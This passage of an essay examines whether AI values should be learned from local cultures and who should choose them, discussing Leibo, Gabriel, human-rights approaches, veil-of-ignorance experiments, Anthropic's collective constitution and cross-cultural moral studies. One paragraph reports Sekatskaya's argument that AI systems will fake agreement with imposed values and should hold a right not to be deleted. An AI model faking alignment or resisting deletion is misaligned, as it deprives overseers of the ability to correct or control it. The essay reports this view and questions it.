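The same data raise doubts about treating each ethnic group as a culture with its own values. The groups' averages differed by 0.10 onions per soup, while the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary, was 0.21 among White participants and 0.28 among Latino ones. A difference of that size accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between individuals. According to a footnote that appears in the preprint but not in the published article, gender, age, race and political orientation together explained 8 per cent.

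Men also shared more than women, and Oliveira and colleagues report that this effect was about twice the size of the cultural one. Men made up 48 per cent of the Latino group but only 22 per cent of the White group. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers controlled for gender, but they trained the agents on the groups as recruited, so the "Latino" agent may be generous partly because it learned from more men. If a difference in average behaviour were enough to justify giving a group its own machine, the case would be stronger for men and women than for White and Latino Americans.

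Sharing also depended on circumstances. In the second round, participants worked in the inconvenient kitchen, and a bot helped a randomly chosen half of them. In the third round, back in the convenient kitchen, the participants it had helped shared about twice as many onions per soup as in the first round, while the rest hardly changed. By then the gap between White and Latino participants was no longer statistically significant.

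Larger studies show a similar pattern for countries. Oliveira and colleagues cite Falk and colleagues' *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018) for differences in altruism between nations. That study surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries and found substantial differences between countries, but even larger ones within them. A country's average is still useful to a developer who knows nothing else about a user, but the user will often differ from it.

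The philosopher Seyla Benhabib argued in *The Claims of Culture* (2002) that cultures look unified mainly to outsiders, while their members live with competing accounts of what their traditions require. If she is right, telling a machine to learn the local morality does not settle whose account it should learn. A grandmother and granddaughter in the same village, for example, may describe its customs quite differently, though both are insiders.

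Leibo and colleagues can answer some of this, because the communities in their account need not be nations or ethnic groups. A trade union has its own norms, and so do the users of a comedy-writing app, who have accepted a certain kind of joke by opening it. However, this appeal to consent works much better for apps than for places, because few people choose the country they grow up in and nobody chooses their caste. Smaller communities also provide less data, which was already a problem for the survey-based methods.

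### When the local norm is unjust

A machine that faithfully learns local morality will learn its injustices too. Leibo and colleagues say that appropriate behaviour is not always good behaviour, and give slavery as an example of something people once considered appropriate. They also describe a milder case from their own culture, where women volunteer more often than men for dull tasks that bring little reward, are asked to do them more often, and agree more often. An office assistant that had learned these norms would ask a woman to take the minutes, and would be working perfectly if judged only by how well it fits local norms.

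Oliveira and colleagues accept that their agents could learn prejudice, and suggest filters to block behaviour that is discriminatory or violates the laws or principles of the society where the machine works. Such filters could fix the office assistant in any country that bans sex discrimination, but they would fail wherever the law itself is unjust. In the South Carolina of Angelina Grimké's youth, a filter based on local law would have let a machine help a slaveholder recover a runaway, but not help the runaway.

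Leibo and colleagues want communities to customise their systems only within "broader societal constraints". These include procedural norms and the condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes. Leibo and colleagues describe them as practical principles rather than timeless values. In their view, particular political systems, such as liberal democracies, defend these principles because they protect pluralism.

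Leibo and colleagues then have to choose where the constraints come from. If the constraints come from the society where the machine works, an oppressive society will supply oppressive ones. If they come from outside, somebody has to decide which standards besides the local morality the machine should follow. Whoever decides will face a problem that Leibo and colleagues themselves describe, which is that people can't easily tell which of their own rules other cultures share.

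It is probably more defensible to accept a few outside constraints, so that a machine could follow local practice on most matters but refuse to take part in a short list of serious wrongs. A doctor working abroad may do much the same when she adopts the local etiquette but declines to perform an operation she thinks cruel. A defender of local learning can fairly add that norms change only when many people act together, so a foreign company's chatbot that lectures its users may only cause resentment. That is a reason for the machine to be tactful, but not for it to help with an injustice. Once a developer adopts such a list, cultural specificity is harmless except on the matters the list covers, where it is a defect.

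### Dissenters and people with several cultures

Local learning can also make it harder for a society to change its norms. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a minority that stuck to its own convention won over the whole group once it reached about 25 per cent of the members. Suppose 100 people live by some norm, and 25 committed dissenters would be enough to overturn it. Machines then join the group's conversations, taking part as much as 50 more people would and always supporting the majority because they learned from it. The group now has the equivalent of 150 members, so the dissenters need about 38 people, 13 more than before. Real societies are messier, but the effect would probably be in the same direction. A machine that keeps learning would eventually adopt the new norm, but only after the dissenters had won without its help.

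Leibo and colleagues would let small groups try out their own norms, protected from larger groups, so that successful norms can spread when others choose to copy them. This would suit a dissenting church or a political movement, which could run its own system. It does little for a teenager who disagrees with her parents and shares their device, because she has no community that could customise a system for her.

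Many people also belong to several cultures at once. The cooking game needed one label per player, although someone with a Latina mother and a White father could reasonably have joined either group. The theory of appropriateness handles such people better because it treats everyone as having several identities, whose importance varies with the situation. A person can be both a Christian and a member of the communist party, for example. Leibo and colleagues cite a hypothesis that societies whose members have more complex identities have less conflict.

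Proponents of this view would give machines more context, including the user's region and social role, local practices, and even the time of day and the holidays. A machine might then judge a situation roughly as a tactful local would. However, the user would have to disclose a great deal about herself, and the machine could still guess wrong about which of her loyalties mattered most in a given quarrel. People often hesitate when they are unsure which norms apply. In an example that Leibo and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Peter Railton, a traveller stranded in Dallas readily phones an old friend there, but if she were stranded in Tokyo she would hesitate to phone another old friend, because she doesn't know how he would take the call. A chatbot that is unsure can ask the user, but a self-driving car can't stop to ask, nor can software that sorts a thousand job applications overnight.

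### Disputes that cross borders

Communities also make demands on outsiders. The examples in Leibo and colleagues include a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, and indigenous communities that try to make developers negotiate within their traditional system of land tenure. Each side may be following its own norms correctly, so a machine that has learned both sets perfectly still has no way to decide what to do. Leibo and colleagues answer that the parties need not agree on values as long as they have ways to settle disputes. People often obey a judge who rules against them because they regard the process as valid.

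This view works well inside a country with working courts, but it is weaker where the parties share no institution. Suppose two countries draw water from the same river and use the same AI system to plan how to divide it. One thinks fairness means equal shares, and the other thinks it means giving more to whoever needs more. They could agree to follow a procedure instead, but communities also differ over what makes a procedure sound. Leibo and colleagues point out that some expect repeatable tests, others defer to elders, and others look to sacred texts. The countries may still reach a compromise, as hostile neighbours often do, but it will be a new agreement that was not part of either country's existing norms, so a machine that had learned only those norms could not have supplied it.

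Outsiders can also misuse local knowledge. Oliveira and colleagues warn that someone could train a machine to imitate a person's cultural identity to win that person's trust, and could do this to very many people at once.

Someone therefore has to decide which community's norms a machine should learn, which limits to place on them, and which side's norms apply in a dispute. Riedl raised part of this problem early, in a talk that the National Academies summarised. He said that different cultures will need different agents, which led him to ask who would decide what the AI sees, reads and learns.

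## The view that the real question is who may choose the values

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel of DeepMind argues that leaving the choice to whoever knows most about ethics would not settle Riedl's question. Suppose a company discovered the true moral theory. It would still have to persuade everybody else, and Gabriel thinks evidence and argument would probably fail. He relies on Rawls's observation that reasonable people can hold different views about how to live. If the company built its theory into powerful machines anyway, it would be imposing values on people who had reasonable grounds for rejecting them. Gabriel thinks this could lead to domination even if the theory were true.

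A doctor who is right that a patient needs an operation must still get the patient's consent. Gabriel treats the choice of values for AI similarly. He calls the problem "political not metaphysical" and wants principles that people with different moral beliefs can all accept as fair.

His objection would apply to a company in Lagos as much as to one in San Francisco, even if the company had perfect data about every culture, because knowing what people think does not give anyone permission to decide for them. A fair process for making the decision, which is a form of oversight, might give that permission. The objection is therefore one in principle only if no process could be fair enough.

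The word "reasonable" is important to Gabriel's argument, which has most force on questions that divide thoughtful people, such as euthanasia or what adults owe their parents. Laws against murder bind murderers who reject them, and few people call that domination. A machine can likewise refuse to help with a murder without everyone's agreement. But someone has to decide which disagreements are reasonable, and that decision is itself a moral judgment.

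Engineers also cannot safely build the machine first and choose its values later. Gabriel points out that reinforcement learning, which maximises a single reward, resembles moral theories on which people should maximise some good. Rights are harder to fit into this scheme, because a right is supposed to hold even when violating it would do more good overall. The people who pick the training method may therefore favour some moralities without meaning to. This worry is probably weaker for current chatbots, which developers can train on written principles about rights, than for the reward-maximising agents Gabriel had in mind.

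### Agreement on human rights

Gabriel considers three ways to find fair principles. People may already agree on some, they might agree if nobody knew which principles would favour them, or they might combine their conflicting views using a rule such as voting.

Rawls called the first kind of agreement an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for different reasons. One person may support a ban on torture because human life is sacred, and another because a state that tortures endangers everyone. A developer could look for such a consensus in each country separately, as a more demanding version of local learning. Gabriel thinks this would work only up to a point. Local standards can be oppressive or clash across borders, and governing a territory does not give anyone the right to decide how AI treats the people in it. AI may also be hard to divide by country. Governments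 have changed how the internet works within their borders, but the same basic protocols still shape it everywhere.

Human rights are the main candidate for a standard that applies across borders. Prabhakaran, Mitchell, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) defend this proposal in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*. In their view, a machine that violates human rights cannot be ethical, though respecting them does not rule out other bad behavior. Communities could add their own values to this minimum.

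Some critics reply that human rights are Western too. When the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948, most of Africa was under colonial rule and had no vote. Prabhakaran and colleagues answer that the drafting committee included representatives of China, Chile, Lebanon, India and the Soviet Union, and that two treaties of 1966 drew on a larger group of countries. They accept that Western states have sometimes used rights as a political weapon, but point out that people have also claimed rights against Western powers in anti-colonial movements and against their own rulers in the Arab Spring. They also cite the political scientist Jack Donnelly, who regards the Declaration as a minimal response to the threats that modern institutions pose to human dignity. On that account, rights matter wherever such institutions exist, regardless of who first wrote them down.

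This is the right kind of evidence for Gabriel's purposes, because if a principle's authority depends on whether people accept it now, the nationality of its first supporters hardly matters. But the evidence is incomplete, since protesters who demand a right show only that they themselves accept it, and a government can sign a treaty that most of its citizens have never heard of.

Dismissing rights as foreign also has dangers. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong warned in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020) that bad actors can use culture to justify ignoring important values, for example by claiming that the local culture has no concept of privacy or approves of state intervention. Wong also criticised supporters of the human-rights approach for neglecting cultural diversity, and did not think that every appeal to culture was an excuse. A developer who hears that some people do not care about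 privacy should therefore ask who is speaking for them, and whether people who disagree can safely say so.

Rights also leave many questions open. According to Gabriel, negative rights, such as the right not to suffer violence, have wide support but only rule some actions out, while positive rights to goods such as health care and education give more guidance but have less support. Neither kind would settle whether the hospital with one kidney should consider a patient's age. Human rights doctrine also deals mainly with how states treat individuals, so someone has to work out what it requires of a chatbot.

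More specific codes have a different problem, which is that people can agree on the principles but disagree about what they mean. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena reviewed 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in 2019 and found that they were converging on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But Gabriel notes that the same review found deep differences over what those words meant and how to apply them, and that Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. For example, two people can both want AI to be fair, but one may mean that it should be unbiased and the other that its profits should go to the poor.

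### Choosing without knowing who you are

In Rawls's thought experiment, people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance". They do not know their place in society or their own moral beliefs, so they cannot choose principles to favour themselves. Gabriel expects that people behind the veil would want AI to be safe and would rule out uses that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests they would want humans to keep some control over AI and would oppose large gaps between those who gain from it and those who lose.

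Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tried a simplified version of this on real people. Across five online studies, 2,508 participants played a tree-harvesting game in groups of four. Each member had a field, and the fields ranged from sparse to dense. The other three members were bots, although participants usually believed they were people. Each participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow when helping the group. It could collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in the dense fields, or it could help the members with the worst fields. The control group already knew which field they had, while those behind the veil found out only after choosing. All participants expected a larger bonus for a larger harvest, so a generous choice could seem to cost them money.

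In four of the five studies, participants behind the veil were more likely to help the worst-off. In the two largest studies, with about 890 participants each, the odds of this choice were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high as in the control group. Odds 2.6 times as high would turn an even split into 72 to 28.

The researchers then gave each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another round. Some participants now had a selfish reason to change their minds. In the second study, some who had chosen to help the worst-off, and had benefited, were given good fields. Of these, 66 per cent of the veil group kept to their choice, against 30 per cent of the control group. Among those who had chosen to maximise the total harvest and now stood to lose by it, only 29 per cent of the veil group and 33 per cent of the control group repeated their choice.

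People's choices behind the veil seem to have reflected concern for fairness more than caution about ending up with the worst field. In the first study, by one statistical measure, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for about 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for about 6.5 per cent. Political orientation accounted for even less, so Weidinger and colleagues suggested that the veil could help people with different politics agree.

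The experiment provides less evidence about people from different cultures, since participants in at least the first four studies lived in the United Kingdom. Weidinger and colleagues note that earlier veil experiments gave fairly stable results across cultures. Those experiments took place in India, Sweden and the United States, the researchers told PsyPost in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), and they want to see theirs repeated in a wider range of places. In the fifth study, which called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed them only as charts, the veil had no clear effect. If the effect depends on describing the options in words, it may also depend on how "most disadvantaged" is translated.

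More importantly, this veil hid only the participant's field. Rawls's veil also hides people's moral beliefs, which no experimenter can hide. A participant who thought that hard work deserves a reward still thought so behind the veil. The results show that people can briefly set aside their own interests, but leave open whether they can set aside their upbringing. Participants also had only two principles to choose from. In other experiments, people have favoured a mixture that guarantees the worst-off a minimum and then gives the group as much as possible.

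Philosophers have long complained that the veil abstracts too much from real life. Oklahoma State University's *Unit 5*, a course text on justice, accepts some of this criticism but defends the veil as a way to notice how our own concerns bias our thinking. The experiment supports this more modest use quite well.

### Votes, users and a contract with machines

Gabriel's third way draws on social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's views into one decision. He doubts that a machine could continually combine everyone's preferences. People's preferences are often inconsistent, and theorems by Kenneth Arrow and others show that no rule for combining rankings can meet a few mild conditions all at once. He is more hopeful about people debating and voting on an AI system's basic principles. A vote can make a principle legitimate as well as sensible, because the people who live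 under it have actively endorsed it. But someone must first decide who gets to vote, and whether the voters are individuals or states.

It might be better to leave as many choices as possible to each user. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), several of whose authors work at leading AI companies, distinguishes "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". A woman who asks a chatbot to help her keep a religious fast has authorised it to guide her. The developer has no permission to train the chatbot to nudge her towards giving up the fast because the developer thinks she would be happier without it. Leaving choices to users would settle many disputes about personal advice, but not cases in which one person's choice affects others, such as the kidney case. The developer also still chooses the default for everyone who never changes the settings.

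All these proposals assume that humans choose the values. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, questions this assumption. She starts from the fact that humanity has no agreed list of values, and that even moral philosophers and legal scholars could not produce one they all accepted. She does not conclude that there are no moral truths.

Sekatskaya also argues that advanced AI systems will be agents in their own right and will fake agreement with values that people force on them. She therefore proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" between humans and machines. AI systems would have a legal right not to be deleted, and would own their weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and the computing resources they need to exist. In return, they would pay taxes and be subject to the law. Much of this depends on disputed claims about what AI systems are or will become.

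The contract would not end disagreement between cultures, because it treats humanity as a single party. Before humans could agree on terms with a machine, they would have to agree among themselves what to ask for. Sekatskaya leaves the exact terms to a broad public debate, which would need a fair procedure of its own. But if AI systems come to have interests that matter morally, she is right that a procedure that consults only humans leaves them out.

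### Who chooses now

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, let members of the public write rules for an experimental model. At the time, Claude followed a constitution that Anthropic employees had compiled, partly from the Universal Declaration. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how Anthropic and a partner organisation, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Software sorted the voters into two groups by their opinions, and the organisers kept only statements with enough support in both.

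The public's constitution shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's, but put more weight on impartiality and on the needs of people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one small model on each document. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed slightly less bias in all nine social categories that Anthropic tested. Both models' answers to opinion polls were still closer to those of American liberals than to those of conservatives.

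The organisers made many of the decisions themselves, without the voters. They admitted only people who had recently talked and read about generative AI, because others had been confused in a pilot. This excluded people who ignore AI news but still have to live with AI. The organisers also discarded statements they judged irrelevant or unworkable, merged similar ones, and rewrote the rest in the form that training required. Anthropic published these decisions and admitted to doubts about some of them, such as whether removing duplicates had made the constitution less faithful to majority opinion.

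The rule that both groups had to agree also excluded a question on which cultures often differ. Some participants wanted AI to put the common good above individual rights, and others wanted the reverse, so neither statement entered the constitution. A model trained on it will still lean one way or the other when a user asks about a duty to her family. Its answer depends on the rest of its training, which in current models tends to favour the individual, so a procedure that keeps only what everyone accepts can leave the most disputed values unchanged.

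The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. The company reported in its 2024 model card for Claude 3 that it had taken a principle on disability rights from the public exercise and added it to Claude's constitution.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced that constitution with a much longer one that explains the reasons for its values instead of just listing principles. The title page of *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), credits five named people, several Claude models and "many other contributors". In its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says it sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, but doesn't mention a public vote. Consulting Claude is a small step towards what Sekatskaya wants, though a model that Anthropic trained is hardly independent of the company.

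Anthropic treats the constitution as the "final authority" on how it wants Claude to behave, so all other training should be consistent with it. Publishing it lets outsiders see what the company intends and object, but Anthropic used the text in training before publishing it. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reports that a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce the text in late 2025 and that Anthropic then confirmed this use. Anthropic calls the constitution a living document and promises to keep an up-to-date version on its website. Critics may therefore influence later versions, but the company decides what goes in.

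In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI reported asking more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and comparing their views with its Model Spec, a published document on how it wants its models to act. It reported that participants largely agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI adopted some of the changes their answers suggested and declined others, so participants had some influence but OpenAI made the final decision.

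In China, the state sets some of the values itself. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require companies offering these services to the public to uphold the "core socialist values". These are twelve values that the Communist Party has promoted since 2012, including patriotism, harmony, freedom and equality. Regulators published a draft for comment in April 2023 and relaxed several requirements in the final version, but the consultation was about the rules for AI, not about which values the country should have.

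On Gabriel's account, whether a government has a better claim than a foreign company to choose a country's values depends on whether the people who live there endorse them. Where people cannot safely reject the official values, their silence is not evidence that they agree. Companies do only somewhat better by this standard. Their users can switch to another chatbot, but Zhang and colleagues found that in English it will probably lean toward the same values.

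### Whether fair procedures are cultural too

Fair procedures also come from particular cultures. According to *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, Rawls meant his theory to be the moral basis of a democratic society. Gabriel's three methods start from the conviction that people are free and equal. The rule "one person, one vote" is not neutral between the view that religious elders should settle moral questions for everyone else and rival views.

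Voting on the procedure would not help, because people could also disagree about how to run the vote. If every procedure needed approval from an earlier fair procedure, nobody could ever begin. Gabriel acknowledges the risk of such a regress.

Parliaments and courts face the same regress. No country's first constitution came out of a process that everyone had already accepted. People later came to accept some constitutions, partly because they could amend them and partly because those who lost one decision might win the next. A critic who accepts human institutions on these terms cannot use the regress alone to rule out machines. People who disagree about values can also sometimes agree on a procedure. Two families who disagree about whether age should count may both accept a lottery for the kidney.

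Still, developers sometimes cannot choose a procedure without taking sides. Suppose a company wants to train a model for a village whose elders insist that only men may represent it. If the company surveys the women, it overrules the elders, and if it doesn't, it helps the elders silence the women. Either way it needs a moral reason, such as that people who must live with a decision should have a say in it.

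That principle is shaped by culture, but it is harder to reject than most because anyone who complains that a machine imposes foreign values on them is relying on something close to it. An elder who objects that nobody consulted his village will have trouble explaining why its women need not be consulted. He could answer that the right to decide belongs to communities, not individuals, so the argument does not prove him wrong. But he would then have to defend a view about who may speak for a community, and pointing out that the opposite view is Western would not be enough.

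A fair procedure can also produce a bad result. Gabriel says any process for choosing AI's principles must be able to cope with widespread moral error, including our own. Someone who lost a fair vote can accept that the majority had the right to decide and still think it decided wrongly. Settling who may choose the values therefore leaves open which values they ought to choose.

The objection in principle also applies to procedures for choosing values, because no procedure will satisfy everyone, but it counts no more against machines than against courts. Companies and governments could still do much better than they do now. In none of these four cases could the people consulted overrule the company or government that consulted them.

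## How much the world's moralities share

Who chooses a machine's values matters most where different choosers would pick different values. In the earlier example of two groups, group A's share of the data changed the result only because the groups disagreed about the act. On questions that people everywhere answer alike, a developer could collect judgments in Lagos or in Denver and end up with the same machine. If the world's moralities agree on a large core of questions, a machine could learn those answers from almost any source, and cultural specificity would be a problem only for the remaining questions.

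Societies can agree on what matters morally (for instance, that it is good to help one's family), how it ranks against other things that matter, whom people owe it to, and why it matters. Two societies can agree on one of these and differ on the others. The evidence for a shared core is much stronger on what matters than on the rest.

### What counts

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) used anthropologists' field reports to test the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to the problems of living and working together. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, repaying favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting other people's property.

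The researchers used a standard sample of 60 societies from six regions. A trained ethnographer had stayed in each society for more than a year, and an archive held at least 1,200 pages of reliable material on it. Two of the researchers read 3,460 paragraphs and recorded whether each one presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, checked the relevant paragraphs. The paragraphs contained 962 moral verdicts on the behaviours, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk, a Pacific people, among whom stealing openly could be admirable because it showed that the thief feared nobody. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk presented respect for property as morally good.

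The researchers did not find all seven values in every society. They found approval of respecting property in 54 societies and of helping kin in 47, but of dividing disputed resources in only 9. Some of the gaps probably come from thin records, since societies with more paragraphs in the archive also tended to show more of the values. In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used software to extend the search to texts from 256 societies, and again found most of the seven values in most societies. Their study is a useful check on the hand coding, but it is hardly independent, because the two studies share an archive, a theory and an author.

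The coding rules also made approval somewhat easier to find, because a paragraph that merely mentioned "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval. Part of the result may therefore reflect how ethnographers write. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of belief in gods who punish wrongdoing, warns that databases of this kind suffer from missing data, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding. These are good reasons to distrust the exact counts. But missing data is more likely to make a shared value look absent than to make an absent one look shared, and if any of the 60 societies had thought it wrong to help a relative, an ethnographer would probably have mentioned it.

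A bigger limitation is that each heading can cover very different practices. Curry and colleagues note that societies varied considerably in who could own what, and that some allowed people to own other people. A slaveholding society and one that had abolished slavery could therefore both count as respecting property. Taking revenge for an injury and paying a debt both counted as reciprocity.

The seven headings also leave out a good deal of morality. In a comment published with the article by Curry and colleagues, the psychologist Paul Bloom points out that people everywhere have moral views about sex and the treatment of the dead, which have little to do with cooperation. He also suspects that walking up to a stranger and punching them would be wrong in any community, yet hitting is not on the list. So the shared core may be larger than seven items, while some of the most disputed subjects,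 including purity, lie outside it. PsyPost (2024) describes a study in which 3,902 people in 19 nations answered a questionnaire on moral values. Their answers differed significantly, most of all on purity.

### How things rank

Curry and colleagues could tell from field reports whether a society held a value, but not how strongly. They had the impression that some societies put family before the group, while others put the group first. Some seemed to treat revenge as an overwhelming duty, while in others keeping the group together mattered more.

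Surveys give similar results. Curry and colleagues summarise a study in which students and teachers in 20 countries rated 56 values. Conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) came "close to universals". But the first three mattered more in communal societies, while universalism, self-direction and stimulation mattered more in societies built on contracts. Eriksson's *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* describes a survey of everyday norms in 90 societies, which found that a single dimension explained the differences: the priority a society gave to concerns about individuals, such as care, over concerns that bind a group, such as purity.

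Dilemmas in which one person must die to save several are a more direct test, because they force a choice. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues published answers to three of them from people in 42 countries. In every country, people were more willing to divert a trolley with a switch than to push a man off a footbridge, but countries differed substantially in how many people accepted each act. A team led by Bence Bago ran similar experiments in 45 countries. People in Western, Eastern and Southern countries found a sacrifice less acceptable when it involved using physical force on the victim. In the West, this effect depended on whether the harm was intentional, but the evidence elsewhere was inconclusive.

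These results show that people in different countries rank the cases in the same order, but not that they agree on what to do in each one. Suppose that 80 per cent of people in one country would pull the switch and 50 per cent would push the man, while in another country 40 per cent would pull the switch and 20 per cent would push the man. People in both countries find pushing worse, but a majority would pull the switch only in the first. A machine that had to decide whether to divert the trolley would still need a rule for which country to follow.

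Studies of small societies complicate even the order. The Yali, who farm in the highlands of Papua, were less willing than Western participants to sacrifice one person to save five. Soon afterwards, other researchers found that an indigenous group in Nicaragua strongly favoured the sacrifice. Michał Białek, who worked on the Yali study, told PsyPost (2021) that understanding this variation "seems to be harder than we thought". H. Clark Barrett and colleagues reported in 2016 that small-scale societies also differ in how much a person's intentions count. In some, people judged certain accidental harms almost as severely as deliberate ones.

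The Moral Machine experiment (2018) found that respondents around the world tended to prefer saving more lives to fewer, and people to animals. But the countries fell into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters, and the preference for saving the young over the old was much weaker in the Eastern one. The families waiting for a kidney disagree about whether to favor the young, so the shared preference for saving more lives would not help a hospital that has only one kidney to give.

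### Whom people owe it to

In Curry and colleagues' coding instructions, respecting property included not stealing "from your group at least". A society that punished theft from neighbours and celebrated raids on strangers could therefore support the claim that respect for property is universal, though most people would see a large difference between its morality and one that forbids stealing from anyone.

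According to Dolan (2026), in *Does a forest matter more than a foreigner?*, Işıl Ayça Akkuş, Bastian Jaeger and colleagues analysed how 6,561 university students from 41 cultural groups ranked those to whom they might owe something. Each student placed each of 30 people, animals and other entities in one of four rings. The innermost ring, worth three points, was for entities whose welfare the student felt a strong personal duty to protect, and the outermost, worth none, was for those that deserved no moral concern.

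Students broadly agreed in placing family and friends at the top of the scale and murderers at the bottom. An earlier version of the paper, *Exploring cultural and individual differences in the hierarchy of moral concern*, reports that 11 of the 13 rankings previously found in the United States also held on average across the 41 groups. Chinese participants in *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* showed a similar order, with family at the core and foreigners near the edge. However, only 21 of the 41 groups placed foreign citizens and political opponents above coral reefs and old-growth forests. Groups from countries culturally closer to the United States were more likely to reproduce the American order.

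The students were 21.6 years old on average, and students from different cultures probably resemble one another more than their grandparents do, so the study may overstate agreement between cultures. But not all of the disagreement is cultural. *Cross-Cultural Insights into Moral Expansiveness* combined surveys of 640,178 people, of whom at least a quarter valued nature more than humans and about 35 per cent valued humans more than nature. The national characteristics that the researchers examined explained only 5 to 7 per cent of the variation. A developer who matched a model to each country would still misjudge many people on this question.

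People who rank others in the same order can still differ in how far their concern extends. Two people may both rank foreigners below neighbours, but one may donate to refugees while the other feels that foreigners are none of his business. *Moral Expansiveness Around the World*, which compared 36 countries, linked smaller circles of concern to low trust in other people and a sense that society was breaking down.

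### Reasons

*The relation between attributions of mental capacities and moral standing* (2026) found considerable agreement about the reasons for giving an entity moral standing. It surveyed 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines. In every country, the moral standing people gave an entity was most strongly associated with how sentient they thought it was. People may not have been consciously reasoning from sentience, but the same pattern in six such different countries is unlikely to be a coincidence.

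People agree much less when they explain particular verdicts. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had five people annotate 500 short moral cases, with three judging each case. They agreed on the verdict about 88 per cent of the time. In some cases they also chose the principles behind their verdict from a list of ten, which included harm, gratitude and keeping promises. Of the principles that at least one of two annotators chose, both chose on average 42 per cent in cases about everyday wrongs and about 27 per cent in cases about duties and excuses. Five annotators can't represent any culture, let alone several, but their answers show that people who usually agree on verdicts can have quite different reasons for them.

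Stories offer another way to study how people interpret right and wrong. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) took plot summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries, translated each into 14 languages, and asked three people per translation to write down the story's moral. They use Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper to illustrate how readers can differ. One reader may conclude that hard work pays off, and another that those who have plenty should share.

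Wu and Piper then measured how similar the 588 morals were in meaning. For readers of the same story in different languages, the average similarity was 0.42 on a scale where 1 means identical. For readers in the same language, it was only 0.011 higher, which could be due to chance. Two Brazilians seem to disagree about a story almost as much as a Brazilian and a Korean do. This is weak evidence against a shared core, and Wu and Piper warn against drawing conclusions about cultures from so small a sample. The result is a problem for Riedl's plan to teach machines a culture's values through its stories, because much of the lesson seems to depend on the individual reader.

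People's different moral reasons may not matter while they lead to the same verdict, as when people support a ban on torture on different grounds. But someone who opposes torture because life is sacred also has a reason to object when a dying patient asks for help to end her life, and the ban's other supporters may not share that reason. A machine that had learned only the ban would have no basis for choosing between their views on the patient's request.

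### A job for a nephew

Suppose a manager has one job to fill. Her nephew needs the work and could do it adequately, but a stranger interviewed better. Curry and colleagues' coding instructions list "giving preferential treatment to your family" as an example of helping kin. Their examples of fairness include dividing the gains of shared work impartially or by contribution, as opposed to showing favouritism. Many societies approve of both helping kin and being fair.

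Let k be the weight that a society gives to loyalty to kin and f the weight that it gives to fairness to strangers. If hiring the nephew would serve the first by an amount x and offend against the second by an amount y, the manager should hire him when

k × x > f × y

The evidence from 60 societies supports k > 0 and, on far fewer observations, f > 0, but it does not determine the ratio of k to f, which decides the case. Two societies can both count as evidence for the same universal values and still decide it differently. When x and y are equal, a society with k = 2 and f = 1 favours the nephew, while one with k = 1 and f = 2 favours the stranger.

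Curry and colleagues propose a way to resolve such conflicts. On their theory, cooperative behaviour is bad only when it gets in the way of some larger cooperation, as when loyal thieves work together to rob a bank. This may favour the stranger, since a company that hires on merit lets people who have never met rely on each other. But where courts and employers are unreliable, a family that looks after its own may be the only cooperation people can count on. The theory predicts that priorities will vary with such conditions, so two managers who apply it correctly could hire different people.

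There is also evidence that societies weigh these duties differently. *Massive study upends our understanding of the psychology of collectivism* (Dolan, 2026) describes research by Thomas Talhelm and colleagues on more than 12,000 people in 100 cultures. Earlier questionnaires often failed to find the expected differences between East Asian and Western societies, and one analysis ranked Japan as less collectivist than the United States. Talhelm and colleagues argue that these questionnaires mixed up binding duties to close relations with warm feelings towards people in general. When they measured the duties separately, along with the weaker obligations to strangers that accompany them, they found large differences. Some apparent agreement between cultures may therefore come from the wording of the questions, which is also a reason for caution about tests that score language models against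 surveys.

Nobody in that study had to choose between a nephew and a stranger, and plenty of managers in Tokyo would hire the stranger. But a chatbot that had learned only the shared core could tell the manager only that family and fairness both matter, which is true more or less everywhere and which she already knows.

### What a shared core could settle

A core of this kind would have been enough to teach Quixote's agent not to rob the pharmacy. Stories or judgments from almost any society could have supplied the rule against theft, as long as the training marked theft as wrong. The same probably goes for betraying a friend for money, neglecting a child, or hitting someone without provocation. In such cases nearly everyone recognises the wrong, and there is little to weigh against it.

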